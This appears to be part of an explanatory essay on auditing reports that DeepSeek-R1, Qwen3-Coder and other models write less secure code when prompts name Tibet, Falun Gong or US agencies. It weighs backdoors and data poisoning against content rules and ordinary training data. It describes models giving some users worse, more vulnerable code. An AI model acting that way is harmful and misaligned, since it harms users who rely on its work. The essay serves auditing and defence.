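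Earlier results from the same company fit a broader explanation, that the model may write worse code for any group it has learned to associate with wrongdoing. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, in September 2025 the baseline rate was about 23%, and it rose to more than 42% for projects linked to the Islamic State. That rise is much larger than the one for Tibet, and hostility to the Islamic State is not unique to China. The Decoder also mentions the more mundane possibility that the training data contain less high-quality code connected with places like Tibet.

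DeepSeek had not officially responded to these earlier findings when Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* appeared.

### A failed replication

An independent attempt to reproduce the result, described in gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, found no noticeable difference between the triggers and a neutral control in any of its tests. Two researchers on an AI safety training programme tried two of the prominent triggers and the control on 20 tasks, with five runs of each. They graded the code from 1 to 5, then tried again with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. They also ran 282 examples from CyberSecEval 4, which checks code with a fixed program instead of a language model.

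The attempt is weaker evidence against the original finding than it looks. A real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach the usual standard of statistical significance only about a quarter of the time with 100 programs per trigger, compared with about two-thirds of the time with 282, assuming similar rates. In the first experiment, the judge rated 85% of the programs vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for a rise. gersonkroiz adds that the original report omits many details of the design and that neither researcher has a background in security.

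### Later tests of other models

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a related experiment in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American model. Like CrowdStrike, it has a commercial interest, since it is a defence contractor that sells cybersecurity services. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* compares the code that each model wrote for "a United States federal agency" with the code it wrote when the prompt named no customer. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It didn't change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6.

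Claude's improvement also depends on the name of the customer, but nobody would call it a backdoor. Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* suggests that Claude takes a federal customer as a sign that the code must be ready for serious use. It says some of the Chinese models instead wrote up to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and then produced worse code. If that reasoning caused the worse code, the mechanism would be innocent, or at least unplanned. But Qwen3-Coder's reasoning was only partly available, so this explanation is hardest to check for the model that changed the most.

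The 130% figure comes from a single task, building an administrator's console, and the company repeated its key tests at most 15 times per scenario. Its prompts also included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but the company gives no vulnerability rates for them, so the experiment doesn't confirm or contradict the DeepSeek-R1 finding. The company also gives no rate for the prompt that names a Chinese government agency, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for Americans or for governments in general.

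Accounts conflict on how the company accessed the models. *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (Help Net Security, 2026) says the trials used both online services and local copies, but a company representative told Fox News that they used only online access (*Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*). An online service can add instructions or filters that aren't part of the model.

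Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it recommends banning these models from government work. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but told Fox News that deliberate backdoors with these triggers were "pretty implausible". Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence didn't support the causal claims, and that real government employees were unlikely to name their employer in a prompt. Heim answers the last objection by saying that coding assistants increasingly read whole projects, so a copyright notice at the top of a file can supply the name without anyone typing it.

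### Why a difference does not identify its cause

Behaviour can become tied to a name in at least three ways. The ordinary training data may contain more criticism of one person than another. This presumably happened with Alpaca, whose unpoisoned version was often negative about Donald Trump. A developer may also train a model to follow content rules. Or someone may have planted the behaviour, either the developer or an outsider who slipped examples into the developer's data.

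Planted behaviour is probably the rarest of the three, which matters when an auditor checks many names. Suppose an attacker has targeted one name out of 1,000 and the audit is certain to flag it. If the audit also flags 50 other names that show a gap for ordinary reasons, each flagged name has a 1 in 51 chance of being the attacker's target. A larger sample would make the auditor more confident that each gap is real, but wouldn't distinguish the target from the other 50.

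Other evidence can separate the explanations, though none of it is conclusive alone:

| Evidence | Ordinary data | Content rules | Planted by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples about the name | Similar slant from many sources | Examples the developer wrote or chose to fit a policy | A batch from one source, with responses that fit their questions poorly |
| Earlier versions of the model | Behaviour present from early on | Appears or strengthens with policy training | Appears when a particular dataset enters |
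| Similar names | Varies with each name's reputation | Covers a recognisable list of subjects | Often a single name |
| Training without the suspect examples | Little change | Little change, unless they include the policy examples | Behaviour weakens or disappears |

The training examples are the most direct evidence when an auditor can see them, but even a suspicious batch might come from an honest annotator with strong opinions.

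Earlier versions of a model are often easier to get. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to DeepSeek-R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tended to produce censored answers from R1. V3 gave similar censored answers, but much less often. Something that changed between the two versions therefore seems to have strengthened the behaviour, which narrows the search. But either new content rules or poisoned data could have been introduced at that stage.

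Such comparisons can mislead if the versions run on different services. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. An auditor who tested only the Amazon copy would have missed the behaviour. On 100 sensitive questions about American politics, neither copy's answers differed consistently from those of the comparison models.

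Changing the name while keeping the task the same can reveal a content rule. Booz Allen paired requests from American agencies about China with matching requests about Russia, and reports that the Chinese models refused only those about China. The company says this happened "in all cases", which is hard to reconcile with its own average refusal rate of 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro on the China tasks. Still, refusals that cover Taiwan, Hong Kong and Falun Gong look much more like a government's list of forbidden subjects than an outsider's attack on one name.

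A sharp difference in how a model treats similar names is not a reliable sign of whether the behaviour was planted. In laboratory experiments, planted behaviour sometimes stayed with one politician and sometimes spread to others, and an unpoisoned model can also treat two politicians very differently.

The best way to test whether the suspect examples caused the behaviour is to retrain the model without them, or with honest responses to the same questions. If the behaviour disappears, the examples caused it. Usually only the developer can afford to do this, and the result still doesn't establish that whoever supplied the examples meant harm.

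A model can pick up name-linked behaviour from another developer's model through training data, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike tested a smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses and found the same biases, often more extreme. The biases don't always transfer, however. Semafor reports that CTGT, a company that sells models trained on other models' outputs, trained one on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while CTGT's model answered that the evidence showed they did. CTGT built its model for financial reasoning, so its training examples may have contained little about politics.

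Proof of intent has to come from outside the model, for example from records of who supplied the training examples, what instructions they worked from and whether they tried to hide the source. A written order to make Biden look bad would be strong evidence. The model's negative answers about him are not proof on their own, because they could equally result from examples written by a contributor who dislikes him.

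### What an auditor can do without proof

An auditor can ask for a harmful difference to be corrected without knowing its cause. *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news report, says the AI security company Hirundo found vulnerabilities in 70% of the applications that Qwen3-Coder wrote for an American defence contractor and 59% of those it wrote for a Chinese one. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, gives the same gap as a 19% higher likelihood. The gap disappeared after Hirundo altered the model, but neither the gap nor its removal proves that the difference was intentional.

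After a correction, the auditor should report both rates from before and after the change. The rates can become equal because the better one fell rather than because the worse one improved, and 59% would be a poor result for any customer. The auditor should also repeat the test with new tasks and check that the model's other abilities haven't suffered.

Others can test a finding worded as "This model writes less secure code for American contractors", and it is enough to justify repairing the model or keeping it away from sensitive work. Wording it as "Someone has backdoored this model" makes it an accusation, which needs evidence about the data and the people who supplied it.

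The cause affects what the developer needs to do next. If content rules produced the behaviour, searching for a malicious contributor will waste time, and the next version will probably behave the same way. If an outsider planted it, fixing the model's behaviour on one subject leaves that person's other examples in the dataset and doesn't stop them from adding more the same way. A developer who can't tell which happened can correct the model first and keep the original weights, the training data and the records of where each example came from to investigate later.
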